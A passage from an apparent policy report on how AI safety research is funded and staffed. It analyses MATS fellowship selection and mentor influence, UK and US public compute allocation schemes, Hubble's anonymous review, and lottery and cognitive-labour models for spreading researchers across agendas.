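| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
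| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

People who chose the empirical track made up 76% of applicants and 85% of those with offers. Selection therefore increased the tilt towards empirical work, but most of the imbalance was already in the applicant pool. The 36 offers counted under theory are a maximum, since some of those people may have joined an empirical stream.

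#### Insiders and newcomers

Applicants with connections to the field did better. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, against 7.2% of the others. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before, against 6.2% of first-time applicants. Applicants with these connections may simply have been stronger candidates.

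Still, MATS is quite open to outsiders. Of the 189 people its mentors ranked, 140 had no referee from an AI safety organisation, and 102 were applying for the first time.

A question asking applicants to rank the risks from AI put more direct pressure on them to agree. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that MATS scored their answers by how closely they matched a reference ordering. The site recommends keeping this score as an effective screen that takes little effort to run. The score may well identify people who have thought about the subject, but it could also mark down someone who has thought carefully and disagrees with the reference ordering.

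### Did application scores predict performance?

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with mentors' ratings of the fellows during the programme. It covers three earlier cohorts because the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet, so the formula above has not been tested against performance.

The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the application data explained. In a small sample, any set of predictors explains some variation by luck. The last column therefore gives the average share that useless predictors would explain, assuming three to five predictors in the first cohort and seven to nine in the others.

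| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 8% | 5–9% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | 11–14% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% | 13–17% |

The site's own figures contradict its conclusion that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in every cohort. After a standard correction for luck, the two later cohorts have correlations of about 0.5 and a little under 0.4. Both are higher than the 0.3 assumed earlier for grant proposals. But these correlations come from the combinations of application features that fit best in hindsight, and no single feature predicted ratings well in all three cohorts. In the first cohort, luck could explain all of the apparent link between applications and ratings.

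The most surprising result came from a coding test, which helped to predict who got into MATS but had correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 with mentors' ratings of those admitted. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* treats this as strong evidence against using the test. That is too confident because of range restriction. MATS had already rejected most people with poor coding scores, and the test may have been useful for doing so.

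The ratings are also a poor guide to whether MATS finds original researchers. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. A fellow could score highly on all four by carrying out the mentor's plan well, but might not if they spent three months doubting the plan.

#### The Yale and London School of Economics studies

Two student groups studied their own admissions to introductory fellowships on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The fellowships were discussion courses rather than research posts, but their organisers also had to choose among keen applicants.

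The Yale group ranked admitted fellows by how involved they later became and compared the ranking with their interview scores. The correlations in four rounds were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group stopped recommending selective admissions, partly because some people who had barely got in became its most active members. But each round had at most 17 or so fellows, so the results were also compatible with interviews being quite informative. In the first round, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.75 to 0.50.

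In apparent contrast to Yale, the EA Society at the London School of Economics found that total application scores explained about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance. But it measured performance partly by how well fellows contributed to discussions, and its interviews were group discussions, so they tested almost the same skill. Total scores did not predict engagement with the group, which is closer to what Yale measured.

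The two groups therefore differ less in their results than in their conclusions. A selection exercise seems to work best when it resembles the task that follows. For a research fellowship, this would favour a short research trial over a CV, though a trial on the mentor's own problem would again select people suited to the mentor's agenda.

### How mentors shape topics

#### Who becomes a mentor

MATS can choose its mentors because more people apply to mentor than it needs. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS had room for 80 fellows. MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust" in which staff choose advisors, advisors rate mentors, and mentors choose fellows.

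MATS had twelve advisors rate applicants out of ten, mostly in fields the advisors knew. It generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to increase research diversity, partly to correct for bias among the advisors. For neglected areas, it paid more attention to specialists' ratings. This resembles a reserve for unusual topics, except that its size isn't fixed and MATS staff decide what counts as diverse.

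The table shows the results by track. "Agency" includes work on agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and learning human values.

| Track | Prospective mentors | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
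| Effective number of tracks | 4.8 | 4.7 | – | 4.4 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. This fits MATS's earlier plan to reduce the "large interpretability dominance" of its research. Selection moved the lead from interpretability to another popular agenda, but the effective number of tracks hardly changed between applicants and accepted mentors, then fell when MATS allocated fellows.

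The diversity rule may still have worked. Without it, the highest-rated mentors might have been even more concentrated, and five broad tracks can hide a lot of variety. The advisors' own fields don't explain the result in any simple way. Six of the twelve worked on control or red-teaming and six on interpretability, yet mentors in those two areas had very different success rates. Only one advisor worked on agent foundations.

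Critics complained that outsiders could not check the process from summary statistics about anonymous advisors. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, but later named ten of the twelve advisors. Some advisors were also prospective mentors, so MATS disregarded their ratings of themselves. That prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but a small group of established researchers still has considerable influence over who joins it.

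#### Who sets the project

Mentors differ in how much choice they give fellows. *Summer 2026* describes a cybersecurity stream that assigns the direction and lets fellows decide on tactics. A control stream offers several projects by default but lets fellows pitch their own. In one agent foundations stream, the mentor and fellows agree on a topic by the second week. The "megastream", a large group of mentors who share applicants, begins with dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitching projects, and fellows get about a week to try some out.

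Fellows have reasons to stay close to their mentor's interests even when they are free to choose their own projects. Twelve weeks is a short time to develop a new agenda, and MATS decides on extensions partly by whether the mentor endorses the fellow. It also uses a double-blind review of each fellow's work, which gives some protection to fellows whose mentors dislike the direction of their project.

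A few mentors can have a large effect. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, equivalent to roughly one in seven of the 446 that MATS had supported by the start of 2026. Mentors can also help a small agenda. The 2025 headcount found eight staff in agent foundations, so two fellows in a stream on that topic would equal a quarter of that number.

Adding mentors may therefore widen the range of topics more than adding fellows. In MATS's *Summer 2025* program, 57 mentors supported 98 fellows, or 1.7 fellows per mentor. A year later, the ratio was 1.2. Part of the drop could come from more mentors sharing projects, but even then fewer newcomers depend on any one person's ideas.

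### The dispute over rising selectivity

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. In a public exchange in late 2025, its defenders and critics disagreed about whether the lower acceptance rate had led to better fellows.

One critic, who hires for another organisation in the field, thought the typical fellow was weaker than in the past. He claimed that half of recent fellows could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He thought MATS was increasingly selecting for the machine learning skills that large employers want, and that more competition made this worse by encouraging applicants to tailor themselves to the test. A mentor added that most projects at a recent showcase looked shallow. He partly blamed incentives, since a finished paper helps fellows' careers more than three months of thinking does. He had started choosing people who would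 be happy to sit and think.

MATS rejected the claim about half the fellows and said that technical ability had consistently risen. It attributed the change in character to a shift among mentors from theory to experiments, which it welcomed. MATS calls people who develop existing lines of research through experiments "iterators", and those who connect ideas into new lines "connectors". It accepted that connectors probably made up a smaller share of each cohort than before, but argued that their number had grown because cohorts were larger and mentor selection took diversity into account.

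Mentors' ratings offer some support for MATS. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten for four successive cohorts, ending in winter 2026. The latest cohort scored highest, though the rise wasn't steady. But higher ratings wouldn't refute the critic's main objection. If more mentors want help with experiments, and MATS finds people who are good at them, ratings will rise whether or not the field is getting the researchers it needs.

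Both sides largely agree that iterators make up more of each cohort than before. They disagree about whether the field has too few people with new ideas or too few people to test them. The number of connectors matters more than their share for widening the range of research, but MATS has not said how many there are. An applicant with no technical background described the likely downside of the shift, saying it was very hard to find a mentor who would make room for open-ended thinking.

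### What alumni do afterwards

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but doesn't explain on that page how it counted them. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), an older survey, reports that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or control, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, responded. The share of all alumni working in the field would be 36% if none of the others did, and 90% if all of them did.

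A later survey had 123 respondents, and according to the selection site's summary, engaged and successful people were more likely to reply. Its employment table is hard to trust, since nearly everyone in some cohorts appears under both AI safety organisations and leading AI companies. When respondents described how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, contrary to the site's conclusion that people mentioned them less often than connections and credentials.

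None of this shows what effect MATS had. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that committed might well have found another way into the field. Simply comparing admitted and rejected applicants can mislead. Applicants admitted by the LSE society were 35% more likely to engage with the group than those it rejected, but the difference disappeared after controlling for application scores. An audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison with the applicants it rejected.

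MATS argues that its main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, so a fellow who would have arrived eventually can count as a success. That is reasonable, but speeding up a career isn't the same as widening the field. The better evidence of widening comes from alumni who founded organisations. The head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, said it "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. The head of Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training, thought its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. Both accounts come from grateful alumni, but they describe new lines of work that wouldn't show up in a count of jobs.

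### Evidence from a science fellowship

Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off score, as the Dutch study of early-career grants did, gives better evidence of a fellowship's effects. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this method on applications from 1980 to 2000 in *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They found that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%.

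This result is more encouraging than that of the Dutch study, which found no such gain in publications. It suggests that support at the start of a research career can make people more productive, and that the success of former fellows isn't all due to selection. The effect may not carry over to AI safety, where fellowships are much shorter and rejected applicants can apply again within months. The comparison also covers only people near the cut-off. We can learn little from it about the two or three best fellows, who would have got in under almost any rule and may produce most of the programme's value.

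An extra paper could also be on any subject, including the mentor's. Fellows begin as their mentor's collaborators, and in the study of eminent life scientists who died early, outsiders rather than collaborators brought in different ideas. To help fellows become independent, a programme may therefore need to fund them after they leave their mentor.

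## How is computing time shared out, and could newcomers get more of it?

Researchers who leave their mentor's team need computing time as well as a salary if they run experiments on AI models. Britain's public computing schemes already combine partial lotteries with priority for first-time users, but only for small awards, and none is specifically for AI safety. The closest evidence on what helps newcomers comes from the Hubble Space Telescope. After its reviewers stopped seeing applicants' names, the share of observing projects going to first-time winners rose from about 6% to about 30%.

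### How computing time differs from money

A funder can divide a supercomputer's time almost however it likes, but unlike money, unused time can't be saved for later. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public computer, has 5,448 GPUs and can supply about 130,000 GPU hours a day. A single idle day would waste enough time for 13 awards of 10,000 hours.

Many experiments also have a minimum size. If training a model from scratch takes 60,000 GPU hours, none of six people with 10,000 hours each can do it alone, and someone who runs out after 50,000 hours may have no usable result. Small cash grants have a similar problem, but a researcher can usually save one grant until another arrives, which is much harder with hours that expire after three months.

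### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. UKRI and the government run the main application routes together. The table shows the award sizes and how many processors a project would need to run nonstop to use its hours in the time allowed.

| Route | GPU hours per project | Time allowed | Processors running nonstop | Earlier use |
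|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | up to 5 | Not needed |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 | Expected, or a one-month trial |
| 2026 open call | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6–320 | Counts towards the score |

#### The Gateway route

Under the Gateway route rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff quickly review each application and sort it into one of three tiers. Every two weeks they award the available hours to the top tier, using a partial lottery if there aren't enough for everyone and giving priority to applicants who haven't used AIRR before. Applications in the middle tier may then enter a draw for any remaining hours. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying and can't postpone their start date once they have the award.

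The priority for first-time users could matter much more than the lottery. Suppose the top tier contains 10 first-time and 20 returning applicants, and there is enough computing time for 12 projects. In an ordinary draw, everyone would have a 40% chance. If first-time users were always chosen first, all 10 would win and the returning applicants' chances would fall to 10%. UKRI doesn't specify in its rules whether the priority is that strong.

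However, someone can be new to AIRR without being new to research. A professor with a private cluster, for example, counts as a first-time user. Many real newcomers can't apply at all, because team members need official email addresses and the project lead's contract with an eligible organisation must outlast the project. These rules seem to exclude independent researchers who live on a personal grant. A fellow on a 12-week programme couldn't lead a three-month project, even if the fellowship counted as a contract, because it would end before the project did.

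AI safety projects can qualify, since UKRI's suggested topics include algorithms that resist attack and explain their decisions. But reviewers also consider whether a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities. This support is probably easier to show for a tool that protects hospital software than for a study of whether models hide their goals.

#### The larger awards

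Applicants to the Innovator route should already have used a Gateway award or its equivalent for small companies, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. Those who haven't can still apply, but UKRI treats their first month as a trial and holds back the full award until they show that their project works at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours. That equals about 14 GPUs running nonstop for a month, which may be difficult for someone still learning the system.

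The route had a budget of two million GPU hours, enough for 13 to 40 projects, and closed in January 2026. *AI open access call* describes a larger, later call that covered the same kinds of work. It offered up to eight million hours, enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum size, and closed in July. Its priorities were scientific fields such as fusion and medical research, and a broad category for AI-driven discovery that included new algorithms.

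Reviewers for the open call scored applicants partly on their previous use of GPUs and on whether their research depended on getting more. This makes sense for an award of a million hours, because an inexperienced team could waste most of it. But the smallest award was 50,000 hours, compared with 10,000 for a Gateway award. UKRI lets Gateway users request an extra 50% once they have used more than 90% of their hours, but that brings their total to only 15,000.

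For both larger schemes, the lead of an academic project also had to be a lecturer or equivalent, so a postdoctoral researcher who did well with a Gateway award could still need a senior colleague to lead the next project. Funders that want newcomers to become independent should probably reconsider this rule before they adjust lottery odds.

### Review by fellow applicants

In both larger schemes, applicants review each other's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025) sets out how this works for the Innovator route:

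1. UKRI divides the applications into two groups, each with its own share of the budget.
2. Each applicant reviews about five proposals from the other group, and never one from their own institution.
3. They have four weeks to give each proposal a score from zero to five stars and write comments for its author.
4. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who doesn't finish their reviews on time. It may also reject people whose reviews are consistently poor or who give low scores without good reasons.
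5. It sorts the proposals into tiers and awards the hours, using a partial lottery where necessary.

Using two groups removes the most obvious reason to cheat. An applicant gains nothing by giving another applicant's excellent proposal one star, because they are competing for different hours. The separation also removes any selfish reason to review carefully, so UKRI has to rely on the threat of rejection.

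Distributed review gives newcomers as much say as anyone else and stops a small panel from blocking a line of work for years. But UKRI doesn't match proposals to reviewers by expertise. If 5% of applicants worked on AI safety, a safety proposal with five reviewers drawn at random from the applicants would have a 77% chance of having none who work on safety. Decisions could therefore reflect the preferences of the majority instead of those of a few established researchers, which might be no better for an unpopular agenda.

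UKRI describes the results so far as positive but gives no figures. Its Metascience Unit, which studies how to fund research, is running more trials. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council is using the method for large grants, and the unit will evaluate the outcome (AHRC, 2026). The trial closest to AI safety is in UKRI's *Next-generation AI* (2026), a call for research on explainable AI. A useful evaluation would check whether reviews were faster and whether unusual proposals did better than they would have with a normal panel.

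### The US national pilot

The American equivalent of AIRR is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, says it has supported more than 800 research projects. In September 2026 the NSF set up an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the centre's funding at $35 million over five years and lists interpretability, security and trust among NAIRR's aims. NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, though MeriTalk reports that senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish it.

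NAIRR helps newcomers mainly by making small requests easy. For a start-up project, applicants write a short description and receive a capped amount of computing time within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). A full request needs a three-page proposal. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* advises researchers to use the start-up project, which lasts up to three months, to prove that their code can handle a larger allocation. Newcomers in Britain can also get a small award quickly and use it as evidence for a bigger one.

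### Computing time for safety research

The largest recent offer of computing time for AI safety comes from Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI. In October 2026 it promised British researchers computing time worth $50 million a year for five years. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that most of this will go to the wider research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. The research will be on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

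If Nvidia's $50 million a year counted as a grant, the company would rank seventh among the funders on Manifund's list for 2026. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU hour, that sum would buy 20 million hours a year, two and a half times the budget of AIRR's open call. Reserving 5% of those hours for newcomers would provide 100 awards a year of 10,000 hours each. Nvidia might have used a higher price in its own valuation, which would leave fewer hours to share.

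It is too early to tell whether newcomers will get any of the computing time Nvidia has committed to U.K. AI safety research. In mid-October, Nvidia had not settled which British cloud companies would supply it or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Carrillo (2026) reports in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that Imperial had given no details of which projects would benefit. A reserve for newcomers would be easiest to add now, before the named institutions and other established groups have made plans for the hours.

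Other support for safety research ties computing time to a grant or a fellowship. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers its grant winners cloud computing as well as money. According to Manifund, the project's pooled fund is more than £27 million, and its backers include Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The project funded fewer than one in ten applications in its first round, so few newcomers will get computing time this way.

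MATS gives its fellows a computing budget, which saves them a separate application but doesn't help people outside the program. At $2.50 an hour, 10,000 GPU hours would cost $25,000, more than the summer 2027 stipend of $19,200. A starter award of computing time could therefore be worth more than a small cash grant to a newcomer who runs experiments.

AI companies have far more processors than these schemes, but they publish little about how they divide this computing power between safety teams. In the best-known case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Such promises are hard for outsiders to check, and they don't help newcomers who don't work at the company.

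### What happened with Hubble

Telescope time resembles computing time in that unused time is lost, the astronomers who win it get it free, and a faint object may need a long observation before it shows anything. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates time on Hubble, has published how many successful proposals came from first-time leaders of Hubble projects. In 2018 it began hiding applicants' names from reviewers.

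| Hubble round | Successful proposals | From first-time leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 25, names visible | 1,772 | 112 | 6% |
| 26, first anonymous round | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 27 | 182 | 51 | 28% |
| 28 | 168 | 55 | 33% |

The first anonymous round is a poor comparison because it focused on medium and large projects, as Reid explains in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*. The next two rounds are more informative, with an average of 53 first-time leaders each, compared with 16 in the earlier rounds, even though fewer proposals succeeded overall. The increase lasted into 2021, when first-time leaders led just under 32% of successful proposals, according to *record number of first time observers* (2021). Graduate students made up 10% of winners in 2020.

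STScI was originally concerned about sex bias. Between 2001 and 2012, proposals led by women succeeded 19% of the time and those led by men 23%, according to Physics Today's *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*. STScI tried smaller changes to the application form before it hid applicants' names. First-time leaders' share was still only 2% and 6% in the last two rounds before names were hidden, so the later jump was probably due more to anonymity than to the form changes.

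These figures don't show how much of the increase came from fairer reviews. More newcomers may have applied once they thought they had a chance, as they seem to have done for New Zealand's anonymous Explorer Grants. Established teams may also have started naming a junior member as leader, because a famous name no longer helped. A graduate student who leads a supervisor's project for the first time counts as a new leader, but the team may still be using the telescope to observe the same things. The figures also don't show whether newcomers' observations were as valuable as those they replaced.

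Even so, this is a much larger change than any grant lottery has produced, and STScI achieved it with reviewers still judging the science. The result led NASA to extend anonymous review to all its general observing programmes, according to Scientific American's *Hubble Telescope Test Inspires Changes at NASA to Combat Gender Bias*.

Funders of computing time could copy the method, but not if reviewers also have to score an applicant's previous use of GPUs. Hubble applicants describe their team's expertise separately from the scientific proposal. A computing scheme could do the same. Reviewers would score the idea first, and staff would then check whether the team can carry out the project and handle any dangerous results responsibly.

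### Dividing a million GPU hours

Suppose a funder has one million GPU hours for AI safety research, as much as the cloud company Voltage Park is contributing to NAIRR, according to the company's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. The funder can support large projects of 200,000 hours, starter awards of 10,000 hours, or a mixture. It ranks the large projects and draws the starter awards by lot from 300 applications that have passed a screen.

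| Large projects | Starter awards | Chance for each starter applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 20 | 7% |
| 2 | 60 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 33% |

Funding only large projects excludes all 300 starter applicants and risks a fifth of the hours on each team. Starter awards alone would rule out every experiment that needs more than 10,000 hours. Collaborators can't easily get around this limit by combining awards, because the draw picks each winner separately. If three collaborators each entered a proposal, the chance that all three would win would be less than 4%.

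The first 20 starter awards involve the smallest loss, because they replace only the fifth-ranked large project. Reviewers may hardly be able to tell that project from the sixth, which would have missed out anyway. Replacing the top-ranked project as well would probably be a much greater loss. This favours a mixture of starter awards and large projects over funding only one kind, unless one large experiment is so important that it needs all the hours.

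If starter winners used only 60% of their hours on average, 100 awards would leave 400,000 hours idle. The funder could instead make 166 awards and expect winners to use nearly all the hours, which would raise each applicant's chance from 33% to 55%. But everyone might want their hours in the final week. Weekly limits on each project would spread out the demand, though they would also slow down anyone who needed many processors at once.

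A funder could also make the awards in two stages. It might use half the hours for 50 starter awards over three months, then give the five most promising projects another 100,000 hours each. Reviewers would have results to judge in the second stage, and a newcomer with no track record could compete for a large award. The funder would have to book the second half of the hours for later in the year, because unused hours from the first three months wouldn't carry over.

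This arrangement would still exclude any project that needs 200,000 hours. It would also favour ideas that show results within three months on about five processors. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, so even a good idea for studying it could look like a failure at the starter stage.

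## Would these mechanisms make AI safety research less concentrated?

A lottery would make AI safety research less concentrated if reviewers now reject good proposals from small research agendas more often than those from large ones. It can't do much for an agenda that hardly anyone applies to work on. It would also allocate only a small part of the field's money unless the largest funders took more applications. None of the three mechanisms adds funders, so any effect would be on agenda concentration, not funder concentration.

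### Who applies and who succeeds

An agenda's share of awards depends on two things:

share of awards = share of applications × (the agenda's success rate / the overall success rate).

Suppose a funder receives 100 fundable proposals, 70 from mainstream agendas and 30 from unusual ones. If reviewers fund 25% of the mainstream proposals and 10% of the unusual ones, mainstream agendas get 17.5 awards on average and unusual agendas get 3. Unusual agendas then account for 30% of the proposals but about 15% of the awards. If the funder drew lots instead, every proposal would have the same chance of being funded, and unusual agendas would get 30% of the awards on average.

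A fair draw leaves the applicant pool unchanged, so it cannot get the funder beyond 30%, although the Austrian evaluation seemed to find that it could. Going further requires a different pool. The table shows what happens if more people with unusual ideas apply, or if the funder reserves 40% of its awards for newcomers, whose proposals are 60% mainstream and 40% unusual.

| How the funder makes awards | Mainstream share | Unusual share |
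|---|---|---|
| Reviewers choose | 85% | 15% |
| Reviewers choose, but twice as many unusual proposals arrive | 74% | 26% |
| Draw among all proposals | 70% | 30% |
| Newcomer reserve, reviewers choose in both pools | 83% | 17% |
| Newcomer reserve, draws in both pools | 66% | 34% |
| The same, but newcomers' proposals are 80% mainstream | 74% | 26% |

The reserve adds only two percentage points when reviewers choose and four when the funder draws lots. If newcomers are more mainstream than everyone else, the reserve leaves the field more concentrated than a lottery alone would. They could easily be more mainstream in AI safety, where many newcomers train under established researchers. Attracting twice as many unusual proposals has almost as much effect as a lottery, even if reviewers' preferences don't change.

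The lottery figures also depend on the screen passing both groups at the same rate. If it passes half of 140 mainstream proposals but a quarter of 60 unusual ones, the draw starts with 70 mainstream proposals and 15 unusual ones. Unusual agendas then get 18% of the awards on average.

Very small agendas would often get nothing. If two of the 100 proposals are on agent foundations and the funder draws 20 winners, there is a 64% chance that neither wins. The funder could hold a separate draw for each agenda to prevent this, but then somebody has to define the agendas and decide how many awards each deserves.

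#### Is there a gap in success rates?

There don't seem to be any published success rates by agenda for AI safety grants, so nobody knows how much difference a lottery would make. The nearest comparison is MATS's summer 2026 selection, in which people who chose the empirical track received 85% of the offers. Drawing lots among all the applicants would still have given them about 76%.

Reviewers' training could create a gap in what gets funded. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, for *Studying People to Study AI*. Technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. A panel of technical researchers might therefore mark down an experiment on how users come to depend on chatbots. But the survey measured attitudes rather than funding decisions, and the researchers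 said the main barriers to such work were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Those barriers probably stop many proposals from being written at all, and changing how proposals are selected would not fix that.

### How much money a draw could reach

Six of the 13 funders on Manifund's November 2026 list take general applications. They are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total on the list.

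Most of the other money comes from funders that have no pool of applicants for a lottery. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Macroscopic accepts emails but doesn't respond to most proposals. These funders could hold a lottery among organisations their staff had identified, but the staff would still decide which organisations were included.

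A lottery could reach more than the 8% of the money because larger funders also run open calls on particular subjects. Coefficient Giving has calls for training programmes and events. Its Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, invites proposals for new AI safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Schmidt Sciences ran three AI safety calls in 2026, all closed by November. Manifund's table also leaves out some open programmes, such as a $5 million fund from the company Mercor. If a quarter of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion went through open calls, which is only a guess, a lottery could reach 21% of the money on the list.

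Funders probably wouldn't want to allocate all their money by lottery. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended 115 grants averaging about $549,000. Many grants of that size keep existing organisations running, and losing a lottery could put a good team out of work.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of the effect on the whole field. Suppose every funder now gives 85% of its money to mainstream agendas and 15% to unusual ones, and the six with general applications raised the unusual share to 30%. Unusual agendas' share of all the money would rise from 14.6% to 15.8%, or to 17.9% with Coefficient Giving's hypothetical open calls included.

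This would hardly change the field's concentration, but it could greatly expand a small agenda. The rise to 15.8% is worth about $22 million a year, which would pay for 145 researchers at an assumed cost of $150,000 each. Only eight people were working on agent foundations in the 2025 headcount. A draw could also cover a much larger share of grants than of dollars. BlueDot made nearly all of its 1,276 grants in 2026, while Coefficient Giving's two public lists showed 88 for the year. The funders that take applications therefore matter much more to an individual looking for a first grant than their 8% share suggests.

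### Why a field might spread its researchers out

Philosophers of science have studied when a community should back more than one approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers two methods for solving the same problem, only one of which can work. With n researchers, a method's chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)).

Here p is its chance with unlimited researchers, and k is how quickly extra people help. Each new researcher adds less than the one before. If there are N researchers in total and the first method is more promising, the best number to assign to it is

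n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

If this is N or more, everyone should use the first method. Suppose there are 100 researchers, p is 60% for the first method and 20% for the second, and k is 0.05.

| Division of researchers | On the stronger method | On the weaker method | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the stronger method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 85 | 15 | 70% |
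| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 73% |
| Best split | 61 | 39 | 74% |

The best split assigns 39 researchers to the weaker method, even though everyone agrees it is weaker, because the hundredth person on the stronger method would add almost nothing. Splitting the group equally is nearly as good.

The second row concerns researchers who only want to win a prize, which goes to someone using the successful method. Each has a smaller chance of winning if the method is crowded, so some choose the weaker one. Self-interest therefore produces much of the benefit without any funder planning it. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) similarly argues that the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first helps to divide resources efficiently among research programmes.

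Funders would have little reason to use a lottery to spread researchers out if ambition alone did it well enough, but for that to happen, researchers need to know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which was harder in that it needed more people. The simulation rewarded scientists for how much they raised their project's chance of success. When they could see everyone's choices, most worked on the harder project, which was the better division for a group that large. When they could see only about half as far, most chose the easier one. At less than a third of the full distance, nobody worked on the harder project.

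AI safety researchers may have the same problem, since there is no complete record of how much money or how many people each research agenda has. Publishing one would be cheap, and it would help ambitious researchers find neglected subjects without a lottery.

### Simulations of funding by lottery

Kitcher and Strevens let researchers choose their own projects, but funders decide which of those projects go ahead. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, adds a funder to a simulation of scientific discovery:

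1. The computer draws a map on which each square is a possible project. Similar projects are close together, and a square's height is the project's value.
2. Researchers start on random squares and work there for two to seven years. When they finish, they add the square's value to the field's total and propose the best project next to it.
3. Researchers whose grants have ended compete with newcomers, whom the computer places on random squares.
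4. The funder chooses among them, and the process repeats for 50 years.

Finished projects lose their value, so researchers have to keep moving to new ones. In some runs, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill of valuable projects elsewhere on the map.

Avin represents peer review as a rule that funds the most valuable projects within two squares of earlier work and rejects everything further away. On large maps (at least 100 squares on each side), a lottery among all candidates produced more total value than peer review. So did a mixed rule, which Avin calls triage, that gave half the grants by peer review and drew the other half from projects too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge. In runs where discoveries moved value around the map, the lottery and triage did about as well on large maps as a funder that knew every project's true value.

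The result depends on how well reviewers can judge unfamiliar work. Peer review improved when reviewers could see further across the map, although triage still did better when they could see four or five squares. AI safety may be varied enough to count as a large map, since its 70 or so agendas could contain thousands of distinct projects, but nobody has measured how well its reviewers can judge unfamiliar ones.

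Triage also differs from the partial lotteries that funders run, because it draws only among proposals that reviewers can't assess. An AI safety funder that wanted Avin's result would need a separate draw for unfamiliar projects, with a screen for competence and harm. The simulation doesn't need a screen because every project in it succeeds and none does damage. Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model.

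#### Where the newcomers come from

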